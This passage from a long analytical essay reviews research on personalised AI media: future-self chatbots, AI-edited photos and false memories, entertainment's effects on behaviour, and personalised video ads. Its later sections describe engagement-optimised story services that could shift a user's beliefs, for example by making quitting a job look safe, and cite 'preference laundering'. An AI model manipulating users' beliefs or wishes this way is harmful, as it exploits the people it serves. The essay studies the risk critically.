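The experiment recruited 400 people and kept 344 after exclusions. They either talked to their future self for at least ten minutes, talked to an ordinary chatbot, filled in the life-story questionnaire without a conversation, or did nothing between the two surveys. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 points among those who talked to their future self, 0.12 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.04 with the questionnaire, and rose by 0.21 in the group that did nothing. The difference between the future-self and ordinary-chatbot groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The ordinary chatbot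 reduced feelings of being unmotivated nearly as much as the future self did, by 0.58 points compared with 0.77.

Future self-continuity (how connected people feel to their future selves) rose by 0.42 points with the full system and 0.22 with the questionnaire alone, so about half the gain may have come from thinking about one's life and typing the answers. The full system had no significant advantage on optimism, self-esteem, agency (the sense that one can reach one's goals) or concern for future consequences, and the experiment didn't measure behaviour.

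The groups also ended up uneven, with 73 people in the future-self group and 103 in the ordinary chatbot group. If more people quit the longer task or had technical problems with it, those who remained may have been more patient or interested. The published test for anxiety adds to the uncertainty, because its degrees of freedom correspond to 380 people, not 344.

The largest gain was in how similar people felt to their future selves, which may not be the right aim. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, cited by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, reports that people act on their intentions more when they feel connected to a future self who is different from them. If that is right, Ruth's older self should care about the same things as she does but live quite differently.

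A longer trial of a related system did measure what people went on to do. van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, randomly assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to three equal groups. All three groups set goals, and two also spent three weeks doing exercises with an avatar of themselves ten years older, either in a smartphone app or in virtual reality. The students followed a structured programme that included lessons on planning and on how personality can change, so the trial was not a replication of Future You.

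Right after the programme, students in both avatar groups pictured their future selves more vividly, felt more connected to them and viewed them more positively than students who only set goals, by 0.35 to 0.49 SD. The virtual-reality group also did considerably better on its weekly goals. By the six-month follow-up, vividness and connection had declined, and the groups no longer differed in how much they thought about the future. Neither version had a significant effect on self-defeating behaviour, impulsivity or grades. These results suggest that an older self can feel real to students for a while without changing much of what they do. Because of its six-month follow-up, this study is a more useful guide to lasting effects than the Future You experiment.

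### Idealised selves and body image

Showing people an improved version of themselves could make them dislike how they look now, but the evidence is too limited to tell. *If I Were the Attractive Celebrity*, a conference abstract, reports that young women became more satisfied with their bodies after watching deepfakes that combined them with a celebrity, and less satisfied after watching the comparison videos of celebrities. The increase in satisfaction was only just significant (p = 0.041). The researchers think the deepfakes inspired viewers by showing them their own potential to be more attractive. That explanation is less reassuring if viewers could only look like the person in the video by having surgery.

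Levy, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Self-conversation with a sporting celebrity enhances later physical exercise*, found that swapping bodies with a sports star in virtual reality affected men and women differently. They think this is probably because more women are dissatisfied with their bodies, but they call the study exploratory.

The four-week fitness trial might have been a good opportunity to look for harm, since participants saw their own face on an ideal body every day, but He and colleagues didn't measure body satisfaction. They measured "wishful identification", using statements such as "I wish I could be more like this AI-generated avatar". Scores rose steadily while interest in the exercises faded. They interpret the rise as growing aspiration, but a person who was becoming unhappier with her body might give the same answers.

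## Altered pictures and false memories

A deepfake of Ruth at a lathe shows her something she hopes to do. AI tools can also alter pictures of things she has already done, and the altered pictures may change what she remembers. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently.

Suppose Ruth owns a photograph of herself at 20 in her grandfather's shed, beside a chair he had mended. She asks an app to brighten the photograph and put a sander in her hand because it looks better that way. If at 50 she remembers mending the chair herself, the edit has given her false evidence of her own talent.

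### How a later picture gets into a memory

Remembering an event involves rebuilding it more than looking it up. Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Longreads, explains that the brain stores an experience by linking its sights, sounds, places and feelings into a pattern. Recalling the experience partly reactivates this pattern, and the rebuilt memory can pick up new material before the brain stores it again.

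In Ruth's case, the original memory fades first. After thirty years she still remembers the shed and the smell of glue, but not what she was holding. The edited picture shows a sander every time she looks at it. Eventually she forgets asking for the edit, and the next time she thinks of the sander, it seems like a memory of that afternoon.

The last of these steps is a failure of source monitoring, which means working out where a memory came from. According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson, whom Requarth quotes, nothing in a memory marks it as real. People judge by qualities such as how vivid it is and how clearly they can place things in the scene. Memories of real events usually have more of this detail than imagined ones, but a realistic picture can supply it. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* points out that people often remember the content but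 forget the source, as when they recognise an actor but don't know from which film.

Even accurate pictures can replace a person's own memories. Elizabeth Loftus, who is known for her research on false memory, told Requarth that her family's house burned down when she was in high school and that a magazine printed photographs of it. She has looked at them many times since and now remembers only what they show.

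### Invented childhood events

In the 1995 "lost in the mall" study, Loftus gave people a made-up paragraph about being lost in a shopping mall as a child, mixed in with real family memories. About 25% came to report a memory of the made-up event. In a larger replication, 35% did.

Other researchers have used pictures to induce false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which participants saw a faked childhood photograph of themselves on a hot-air-balloon ride that never took place, and did guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Half of them developed a complete or partial false memory of the ride.

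The difference between 50% and 25% or 35% cannot safely be attributed to the photograph. Guided imagery, or deliberately picturing the event, could produce a false memory by itself, and the 50% includes partial memories. The experiment still matters for personalised media because the picture was of the participant's own life. A person had to fake the photograph and an interviewer had to present it, but AI can now do the faking in seconds.

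### Synthetic Human Memories

Pataranutaporn, who also led the Future You study, worked with Loftus and others to test AI edits on 200 Americans aged 20 to 73. The researchers told participants they would see some images, then "filtered" versions, and give feedback on the filter. Participants had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including a wedding, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes to put a gap between the two viewings.

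Participants, in four groups of 50, then saw different sets of images or videos. The control group saw the original photographs again. A second group saw a set in which Photoshop's AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression or removing signs of melting ice. A third group saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited set.

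Finally, everyone answered 24 questions about the original photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling. Each question came with a masked version of the picture, which identified it without revealing the answer. People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

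| Second viewing | False memories | Average confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.41 |

People who watched videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, or about 4.6 out of 12 compared with 2.3. This is a very large difference, roughly 1.2 SD. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 photographs that nobody had edited, so the difference isn't due to one group having worse memories. Most of the increase in false memories came from editing the photographs. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't report a significant difference in false memories between edited photographs and videos of them, although people who saw the videos did give significantly fewer correct answers.

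Edits to people produced the most false memories, at 45.3% in the edited-video group and 19.0% in the control group. The paper reports the largest relative effect for edits to the surroundings, at 2.2 times the control rate, but its percentages (33.3% and 9.5%) give a ratio of 3.5. Younger participants were slightly more susceptible. Familiarity with AI filters and distrust of the media made no significant difference.

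The control group had seen nothing misleading, so its 18.9% shows that a wrong answer needn't be a false memory in the ordinary sense. Guessing could also explain part of the edits' effect. Most people probably expect a filter to change a picture's colours, not to add or remove soldiers. Someone who had forgotten whether there were soldiers in a street could reasonably rely on the second picture, without feeling that they had seen soldiers in the first.

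Confidence in false memories was 1.19 times as high in the edited-video group as in the control group. This is some evidence that participants weren't just guessing, because people who are guessing should be less sure. But it was the weakest of the main results. Its overall p-value was 0.035, while the paper gives a stricter threshold of about 0.007 for two of its other outcomes.

The experiment also provides little evidence about warning labels. Every group saw an "enhanced" label and the edits still misled people, so this kind of label doesn't prevent the effect. But the experiment had no unlabelled group, so we can't tell whether the label reduced the effect. A label such as "this picture may contain people who weren't there" might have worked better.

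The main limitation for personalised media is that the researchers supplied the photographs. Participants saw each original for about five seconds and were trying to remember a picture of somebody else's wedding, so they had no memory of the day itself that could contradict the edit. They also took the test within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the errors would have lasted or how easily someone could have corrected them.

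### The news reports of October 2026

This experiment received news coverage again in October 2026. gen-ai.news' *AI-Edited Photos Can Lead People to Form False Memories* (2026) called it "a newly highlighted study". The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *研究发现：AI 可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件*, summarised a Washington Post article that mentioned 200 people, 24 photographs and Pattie Maes, one of the MIT researchers who ran the experiment. These details match *Synthetic Human Memories*. MIT Media Lab lists a New Scientist article about that study from September 2024, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues formally published it at a conference in April 2025. The recent reports describe the same 200 people as the earlier ones, so they don't provide new evidence.

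The Post article covered other work, including an experiment by Mattea Sim of Georgetown University. She had 331 people watch a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. A day or two later, they read an AI-generated summary of the accident, which described a traffic sign either correctly or incorrectly. Nearly 84% of those who read the accurate summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with about 45% of those who read the misleading one. Telling people beforehand that an AI had written the summary did not protect them. The experiment used no altered pictures, and the delay makes it a more realistic test than one that finishes within minutes.

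### Whether video misleads more than a description

If a sentence can create a false memory, the realism of AI-generated video may matter less than people fear. *Synthetic Human Memories* had no group that only read that there had been soldiers in the street, so it can't settle the question.

*Face/Off* (2023) did make the comparison, using films. Some participants watched clips from real remakes of well-known films, such as *Aladdin* and *Carrie*, along with clips from invented remakes, which were deepfakes by YouTube and Reddit users that put a different actor in the role. Others only read descriptions of the invented remakes. The researchers then compared how many people in each group falsely remembered them.

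About 49% of participants were fooled by deepfakes of invented film remakes, such as *The Matrix* starring Will Smith, according to TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes*. But the videos were no more effective than written descriptions, which suggests that people can imagine the pictures themselves once they accept that a film exists. This kind of false memory is also easy to create, because there are so many remakes that few people could be sure they hadn't seen a particular one.

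Video may still have an advantage in other respects. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the research, describes experiments by Hwang and colleagues and by Lee and Shin in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, with or without a photograph. But believing a claim is different from remembering the event. For Ruth, a nightly episode that mentions the day she mended her grandfather's chair could be as risky as a picture of it.

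### Photographs of one's own life

People's own photographs are probably harder to corrupt. Ruth was in the shed, so the picture would have to fit the sounds, smells and feelings she remembers, and she can ask her mother what happened. She also knows what is possible in her life. Loftus told Requarth that someone shown a picture of herself in a Siberian prison would reject it, however odd it felt to look at. In the New Scientist article, which Postimees translated as *Tehisaru loodud pildid võivad meie mälu tuksi keerata*, Philip Beaman, a psychologist at the University of Reading, similarly thinks there is a limit to how far pictures can distort memories before people begin to question them. He says the effect is not new to psychology, but AI lets anyone produce it more quickly and easily.

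These defences work best against large or absurd changes. The sander is small and plausible, and nobody else may remember the afternoon well enough to object. Ruth also keeps the picture among thousands of real ones that she has learned to trust, and she will probably look at it far more often than Pataranutaporn's participants looked at theirs.

Two users of Sora, OpenAI's now-closed app for making videos of oneself, described experiences of this kind to Requarth. Andrew Deutsch made a clip of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. Weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly felt as though he remembered the climb. Elena Piech was more disturbed by videos set in her own flat, which the app reconstructed with the television in the right place and roughly the right wall colours. Both knew the clips were fake, and neither came to believe that the events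 had happened. They both work with this kind of technology, and two accounts can't show how common such moments are.

In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) studied people editing photographs that mattered to them. Twelve Australian residents aged 24 to 56 each brought three pictures, from about one, five and ten years earlier, and edited them with an AI tool. They produced 105 edited versions, then discussed them in interviews.

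Most participants treated faces as off limits. One said an altered face was like "looking at another person", and edits to faces averaged 2.80 out of 5 for realism, where 3 meant as realistic as the original. This fits the idea that familiarity protects people from false memories, since they know their own family's faces far better than a stranger's. In the experiment with the researchers' photographs, edits to people had produced the most false memories. But poor editing may also have protected participants when the photographs were their own, and the tools are likely to improve.

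Participants were much more relaxed about changing the surroundings. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but her photograph looked overcast, so she added sunshine. The few edits to the weather averaged 4.75 for realism, which means that people found them more realistic than the original photographs. The woman edited her picture to match her memory, but if she looks at it in ten years, it will seem to confirm that the day was sunny.

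Eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and asked the tool to give her back her own hat. She realised that if the new picture stayed on her phone, she might forget the swap. Removing a crowd from another of her photographs also removed the pier that showed where she had been. All 12 said that editing made them notice new details or remember things they had forgotten. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these recollections were accurate, so some may have been invented.

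Nobody appears to have followed up these interviews with an experiment on whether altering a picture oneself offers lasting protection against false memories. Researchers could photograph people on a day out, record what happened, and give each person pictures to take home. Some would alter a detail themselves, some would receive pictures that someone else had altered, and the rest would keep the originals. All three groups would take a memory test six months later. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that making the edit oneself offers no lasting protection, because people eventually forget what they changed.

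### Altering pictures as therapy

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also propose beneficial uses for the effect. A therapist might show a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder versions of a distressing photograph, each slightly less upsetting than the last. Someone nervous about public speaking might see themselves giving a past speech with better posture and more confident gestures. They want professionals to supervise the therapy and patients to know about the edits, and they say the aim is not to erase or completely falsify memories.

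No trial has tested these proposals. *Synthetic Human Memories* measured memory errors about strangers' photographs, not distress or self-esteem. The treatment for trauma may not need a false memory. A patient could become calmer while looking at a softened picture and still remember the event accurately, much as people do in exposure therapy. If so, the memory distortion would be a side effect to minimise.

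Altered pictures could be a serious problem for a patient who may have to testify. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recall the case of Steve Titus, whom a rape victim picked, with little confidence, from a set of photographs. By the trial she had become much surer, and the court convicted Titus, who was innocent. A therapist who altered pictures of a crime before the victim gave evidence would risk changing her account and making her more certain of it.

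Eight of Wu's participants suggested using edited photographs to help people with memory difficulties. There is evidence that reminiscence therapy, in which people talk about their past using photographs and other prompts, can improve mood and quality of life, but it doesn't depend on altering the photographs. Adding a date or repairing a faded print might improve a prompt. Adding an object or changing the background is riskier, because a person with dementia is less likely to notice a mistake. Maes's group took a different approach with Memoro and MemPal, which record moments of daily life so users can look them up later. Early tests with older adults were promising, but these systems can help only if the record is accurate.

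## From changed beliefs to changed circumstances

If an edited photograph convinces Ruth that she mended her grandfather's chair when she was 20, her circumstances have not yet changed. The memory would have to lead her to do something, such as putting down a deposit on a workshop, and the workshop would then have to succeed or fail. Apart from a few trials on exercise and saving, hardly any research on personalised media tracks what people go on to do and how it affects their lives. The best evidence that fiction can change people's circumstances comes from television series and a film that many people watched in the same version.

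### Two routes

A work can change someone's circumstances through a belief, as when a story convinces Ruth that most workshops survive and she resigns. It can also change her circumstances without changing her beliefs. A 20-minute episode every night takes about 122 hours a year, or three working weeks, and a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Ruth has also told the service her salary, her mortgage, her husband's doubts and her wish to leave the council. If that information leaked, her manager could learn of the plan before she had decided on it, and she might lose a promotion even if the story hadn't persuaded her of anything.

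Everyone who uses the service pays something by the direct route. The route through belief loses people at every step, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. A company sends 10,000 users a personalised video about leaving a job they dislike:

- 30% of them watch it, which is 3,000 people.
- 10% of those who watch change their minds about their job, which is 300 people.
- 5% of those who change their minds resign, which is 15 people.

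The three percentages multiply to 0.15%. If the same 3,000 people each watched a 20-minute episode every night for a year, they would spend a total of 365,000 hours watching, whether or not any of them resigned.

Even 15 may be an overestimate. If 4% of the 300 would have resigned that year without the video, they account for 12 of the 15, and the video caused only three resignations. But the calculation leaves out people like Ruth, who already wanted to leave. A story might be enough to make them resign without changing any of their beliefs.

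An effect of this size would be hard to detect in an experiment. If 6% of users resign in an ordinary year and the video adds a full 0.15 percentage points, a researcher would need about 400,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could run such an experiment, but a university almost certainly couldn't.

Repetition could raise some of these percentages. The last column below gives percentages, again invented, for the case where the company sends a new video every night for a month.

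| Step | One video | A video every night |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 30% (3,000 people) | 40% (4,000 people) |
| Change their minds | 10% (300 people) | 15% (600 people) |
| Resign | 5% (15 people) | 5% (30 people) |

Repeated episodes reach more people because those who miss one can watch another, although people who ignore one video will probably ignore most of them. More viewers change their minds because a later story may address an objection that an earlier one didn't. The table keeps the last percentage fixed because more episodes don't remove practical obstacles such as a mortgage. Repetition could still raise that percentage a little by making it more likely that a story arrives in the week when someone has had a bad appraisal or seen a workshop to let. Habituation would weaken all of these effects, as it seems to have done in the four-week fitness trial.

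### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy to bring this about, and for a time the law banned advertisements for contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the country watched the eight o'clock soap opera, or novela, on the Globo network.

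Families in the novelas were much smaller than viewers' families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, asked whether this had contributed to the fall in births. They examined 115 Globo novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the three economists could compare changes in births. Suppose that, over the same few years, births fall from 12 to 10 per 100 women in a town that gains the signal and from 12 to 10.5 in a town that doesn't. The extra fall of 0.5 is the estimated effect of the signal. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that births in the two towns would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the signal.

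The actual estimate happened to be the same size. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the published result that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. Among 10,000 women, that is about 950 births a year instead of 1,000. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar reduction. By the blog's account, the signal explains about 7% of the total fall in fertility, so Brazilian families would have become much smaller even without it.

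In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues report several checks on whether Globo went first to places where births were about to fall anyway. Births did not begin to fall before the signal arrived, and a signal in a neighbouring area did not predict lower births. Governments also gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that the network was following a demographic trend.

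If the signal did lower births, the stories seem a more likely cause than television in general, with its advertisements and late evenings. A second network, which showed imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. Parents also seem to have paid attention to the characters. Where people could receive Globo, there was a 33% chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% where they couldn't.

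The effect was also stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines. This is the study's most relevant result for personalised media, because a serial written for one viewer could give her a heroine of her own age every year. The heroines' ages went up and down over time, so a steady trend in births can't easily explain the pattern. The evidence is indirect, though, because the data record where the signal reached, not who watched.

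### HIV testing after *MTV Shuga*

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama made to reduce risky sexual behaviour. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera report a randomised trial of the show in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*. The trial involved 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 and 80 screening locations in southern Nigeria, according to *MTV Shuga*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials.

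Eight months later, people who had seen the show were twice as likely to get tested for HIV. That could be a rise from 3% to 6% or from 30% to 60%, which are very different effects, but either is a change in what people did. Women who had seen the show also had fewer sexually transmitted diseases, so the effect seems to have reached viewers' health. Very few experiments with stories have followed people through to health outcomes.

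The effects were larger among viewers who said they were more involved in the story. Banerjee and colleagues consider this consistent with psychological theories of entertainment, but this comparison is like the one between absorbed and unabsorbed readers of "Murder at the Mall". A young woman already worried about HIV might have been both more gripped by the show and more likely to get tested.

### *Queen of Katwe* and a maths exam

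*Queen of Katwe* is a Disney film about Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the slums of Kampala who learns to read, wins a place at a leading school and becomes a chess champion. *Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) used the film to test whether a story about somebody like the viewer could improve exam results.

In October 2016, 1,500 students from 13 schools in and around Kampala went to the cinema shortly before their national exams. An assistant assigned each student a film at random by drawing a ticket from an opaque bag. About half saw *Queen of Katwe* and the rest saw *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy film. Most of the students had rarely or never been to a cinema, so both groups saw a film to make sure that the outing itself didn't explain the results.

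The younger students, who were about 17, began their exams a week later. Among those who had seen the fantasy film, 27% failed maths. The failure rate was 11 percentage points lower among those who had seen *Queen of Katwe*. For girls, it was 18% instead of 32%, and for students who had scored below the median in a mock exam, it was 21% instead of 54%. Students in Uganda need a maths pass to take accredited vocational courses.

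The film made no difference to the younger students' English results or total scores. The maths result remained significant after Riley corrected for the number of subjects she tested, which makes a fluke less likely. But when she used a model that covered every grade at once, the estimated drop in failures was 5.2 points, less than half as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

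The older students, who were about 19, took their exams a month after the film. Those who had seen *Queen of Katwe* scored 0.13 SD higher overall and were 6 percentage points more likely to apply to a public university. Among young women, the difference in applications was 15 percentage points. Only six of the 12 schools could supply application records, though these covered 559 of the 708 students. In the younger class, girls who had seen the film were more likely to stay on for upper secondary school.

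Riley had only administrative records, so she couldn't tell whether the film had raised students' ambitions, weakened a stereotype about girls and maths, or taught them something about the value of schooling. The timing probably helped, because the students had already registered for the exam and only had to work harder for a few days and not give up in the exam room. Resigning from a council is a much bigger step for Ruth.

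The heroine's resemblance to the students may have helped too. Riley cites an experiment by Nguyen in Madagascar in which a role model raised test scores only if the role model came from a poor background like the students' own. This is some reason to expect a heroine who shares Ruth's circumstances to have more effect than one who doesn't. But Riley's experiment can't measure the effect of resemblance, because the two films also differed in plot, setting and message. Comparing the film with one about an equally determined chess player from Norway would have been a better way to measure it.

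### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

The MTV reality series *16 and Pregnant* began in the United States in June 2009. In 2015 the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine reported that it had reduced teenage births by 4.3%. They compared television markets where many people already watched MTV with markets where few did, because the show started everywhere at the same time and they couldn't compare places that received it earlier and later.

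Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argue that births in these markets were already following different trends. The effect disappeared when they allowed trends to vary with a market's ethnic make-up or unemployment rate. They also found an "effect" when they analysed the data as if the show had begun years earlier.

In their reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) object that the added trends are so closely related to MTV viewing that they absorb the differences that could reveal an effect. They also reproduce a set of tests from an earlier draft of the critique, in which each market could follow its own curved trend. In those tests, the real show has a significant effect, but so do two of 18 pretend shows, one in each direction. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18,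 so this doesn't invalidate the finding. However, a pretend show dated to spring 2004 appears to have reduced births by more than the real one did.

Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The promise and pitfalls of differences-in-differences*, think that statistics alone can't settle the argument. Before the show began, births seem to have been falling slightly faster in markets with more MTV viewers, though this trend was not statistically significant. The recession may also have affected the markets differently. They add that even a long history of parallel trends would prove little by itself. For example, boys' and girls' average heights rise together for years and then diverge at puberty.

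This exchange leaves the 4.3% estimate possible but not established. The same caution applies to Brazil, where the signal was not randomly assigned. The Brazilian evidence is stronger, though, because the signal reached many places at many different times and births fell only after it arrived. The trials in Nigeria and Uganda are stronger still, because random assignment removes the need to assume that the groups compared would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

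### What watching together adds

Each of these works had a shared audience. A typical novela had between 60 and 80 million viewers. A woman who had begun to think two children were enough could assume that her husband, her sister and her neighbours had been watching the same small families. Their agreement would make it easier to act on the idea. Only Ruth reads her episodes, so even if they convince her, her husband won't have read them. A thousand other payroll managers could be reading similar episodes, and each might think she was the only one who wanted to leave.

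The baby names suggest how much an audience can matter. Parents may choose a character's name partly because other people will recognise and like it. If Ruth named her workshop after the heroine of her episodes, nobody else would understand the reference.

Conversation can also weaken a story's influence. A friend who had seen the same programme might say that no bank would lend to a woman in the heroine's position. Ruth is unlikely to hear such objections to her episodes unless she shows them to someone.

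The Nigerian trial tested social influence directly by varying what viewers of *MTV Shuga* were told about other people's views and whom they watched with. Neither change produced results significantly different from those of the show alone, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the effect on individuals seems to have been the important one. This is the best evidence here that a private work could influence behaviour about as much as a shared one, but it is limited. Failing to find a difference doesn't rule one out, and because the trial used organised screenings, even people who came without friends probably had other viewers around them.

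In Uganda, classmates who had seen different films spent the following days together. If students talked about *Queen of Katwe* with those who had missed it, some of its benefit may have spread to the comparison group, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. Those who had seen it could also encourage one another before the exam, whereas a student who watched an equally good film alone on a phone would have no classmates who had seen it too.

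Kearney and Levine cite Twitter posts as evidence of how *16 and Pregnant* influenced viewers, including some from viewers who wrote that the show made them want to take birth control. But in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2019) re-examined the link between the show's broadcasts and online activity about teenage pregnancy, and did not find the positive relationship that Kearney and Levine had claimed. Even sincere posts would not show that viewers went on to use birth control, since people often announce plans that they don't carry out.

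### Clicks on a personalised video advertisement

In a study in *Frontiers*, Kapoor and Kumar (2025) sent personalised AI video advertisements over WhatsApp to a large number of real customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes how they made the videos. Software turned 10 to 15 minutes of footage of the company's brand ambassador into a digital avatar that could speak any script with matching facial movements. The marketing team controlled the messages and used AI only to produce the videos. A customer who had bought dishwashing liquid might see the ambassador greet her by name and ask whether she had seen the new cleaning sheets.

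The researchers randomly assigned 21,328 customers to receive a personalised AI video, a personalised image with text, or a generic video. The personalised video's click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's. An article by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives these gains as percentages rather than percentage points, which would make them much smaller. If 10% of people clicked on the image, a 9.4% increase would add less than one click per hundred people.

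Neither comparison isolates the effect of personalisation. The personalised video and the personalised image both drew on the customer's purchases, so the 9.4-point difference mostly measures the advantage of video over a still picture. The 6.5-point difference comes closer, because both groups received videos. But the generic video gave everyone the same brand message, while the personalised one added the customer's name, a reason for writing to her and often a particular product to look at. A video in which the same avatar recommended the company's bestseller to everyone would have been a fairer comparison.

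Subtracting one figure from the other shows that the generic video drew more clicks than the personalised image, by 2.9 points. The experiment had no generic image, so it did not measure how much personalisation added to an image.

A click also does not necessarily lead to a purchase. Some people probably clicked because a familiar face had just said their name, and they may be less likely to buy than people who click on an ordinary advertisement. Each customer received only one advertisement, and the researchers acknowledge that the novelty may wear off.

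The difference between clicks and purchases affects whether such videos are worth making. Once a company has paid for the avatar, each video costs about $1 by the MIT brief's rough estimate. A thousand of them would cost $1,000 and bring 65 more clicks than a generic video. If one in ten of those extra clickers bought something, each additional order would cost the company about $150. That is a lot to spend on selling dishwashing liquid, but it might be a good price for selling a mortgage or a university course, which would also change the customer's circumstances far more.

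### What people do after talking to an AI system

Two other experiments measured behaviour after conversations with AI. Neither used a story, film or other creative work, so they provide evidence about persuasion and advice, but only indirect evidence about personalised generated media.

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Because donors give up money, this is better evidence of influence than a changed answer on a questionnaire. But comparing AI with human fundraisers can't show how much of its success came from fitting the appeal to the donor, and when other researchers varied the tailoring of written donation appeals, it made little difference. Donating is also a single decision that a person can make on the spot, whereas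 leaving a job takes months, during which Ruth could change her mind at any time.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer, in a randomised trial of about 2,300 people in the UK. Participants had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and those in the advice groups discussed their health, career or relationships. About three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. Yet two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice groups reported no greater wellbeing than people who had simply chatted with the AI.

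People who said they had followed the advice may have overstated how much they did, and some may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. Much everyday advice is also too minor to change someone's life. A chatbot might suggest that Ruth request a pension forecast, and she might do so the next morning and still be running the payroll three weeks later. If the forecast eventually persuaded her to stay or leave, a three-week follow-up would have ended too soon to record it.

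## What speed, repetition and feedback add

A service that writes Ruth a new episode every night can observe how she responds to each one, update her profile and use it to write the next. Everyone who saw *Queen of Katwe* in Kampala saw the same film, and nothing they did in the cinema could change it. Television networks do respond to their audiences, for example by writing out an unpopular character, but this takes them months, and the new script still has to suit millions of people.

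The observation might be only whether Ruth finished the episode. A service could also record where she stopped, what she typed back and whether she asked for a different ending. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that uses such records to predict a person's next reaction. Its developers drew on 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a platform with Chinese-language content. The model uses a history of 150 steps to predict whether a user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new item. A service with an accurate enough predictor could test fifty episodes on a simulated Ruth during the day and send the real Ruth only the one that did best.

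### Three versions of one serial

Suppose the service writes three versions of the serial and sends each to 200 users whose ages, jobs and debts are close to Ruth's. In the first version, the heroine spends several episodes working out whether she can afford to leave the council. In the second, she leaves early on and struggles for a year. In the third, she resigns in the opening scene and by the weekend has more orders than she can handle. The first version keeps 40% of its readers to the end, the second 45% and the third 60%. If the company has set the system to maximise completion, the system will send Ruth the third version.

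Completion figures don't show what readers believe afterwards. Suppose finishing the first version raises a reader's estimate of a new workshop's chances by 2 percentage points, finishing the third raises it by 6, and giving up halfway changes nothing. With 40 of 100 readers finishing the first version and 60 finishing the third, the average rise is 0.8 points for the first (40 × 2 ÷ 100) and 3.6 points for the third (60 × 6 ÷ 100). Completion has gone up by half, while the effect on belief has more than quadrupled, even though nobody at the company wanted to make quitting look safe.

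The same reward could have made quitting look dangerous if readers had been most eager to finish a version in which the bank calls in the loan. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training outputs to increase viewing, replies, clicks or return visits. It moves beliefs in a consistent direction only if the stories that hold people's attention tend to share a message. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems might gradually shift users' wishes towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. It calls this "preference laundering" and supports the warning with argument rather than measurements.

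The service learns much faster from other readers than from Ruth alone. If readers finish one version 60% of the time and another 45% of the time, the service needs about 170 readings of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A large service could collect these in an evening, but Ruth alone would take 340 nights at one reading a night. Her typed replies are more informative than whether she finished, so the service could learn some of her tastes sooner, but much of the personalisation would still be based on what worked for people like her.

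### How Meta trained its chat characters

The best-documented commercial example is Meta's AI Studio, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the model that plays these characters. The model bases each reply on the character's description and the conversation so far, so it adapts to a user mainly through what she has typed.

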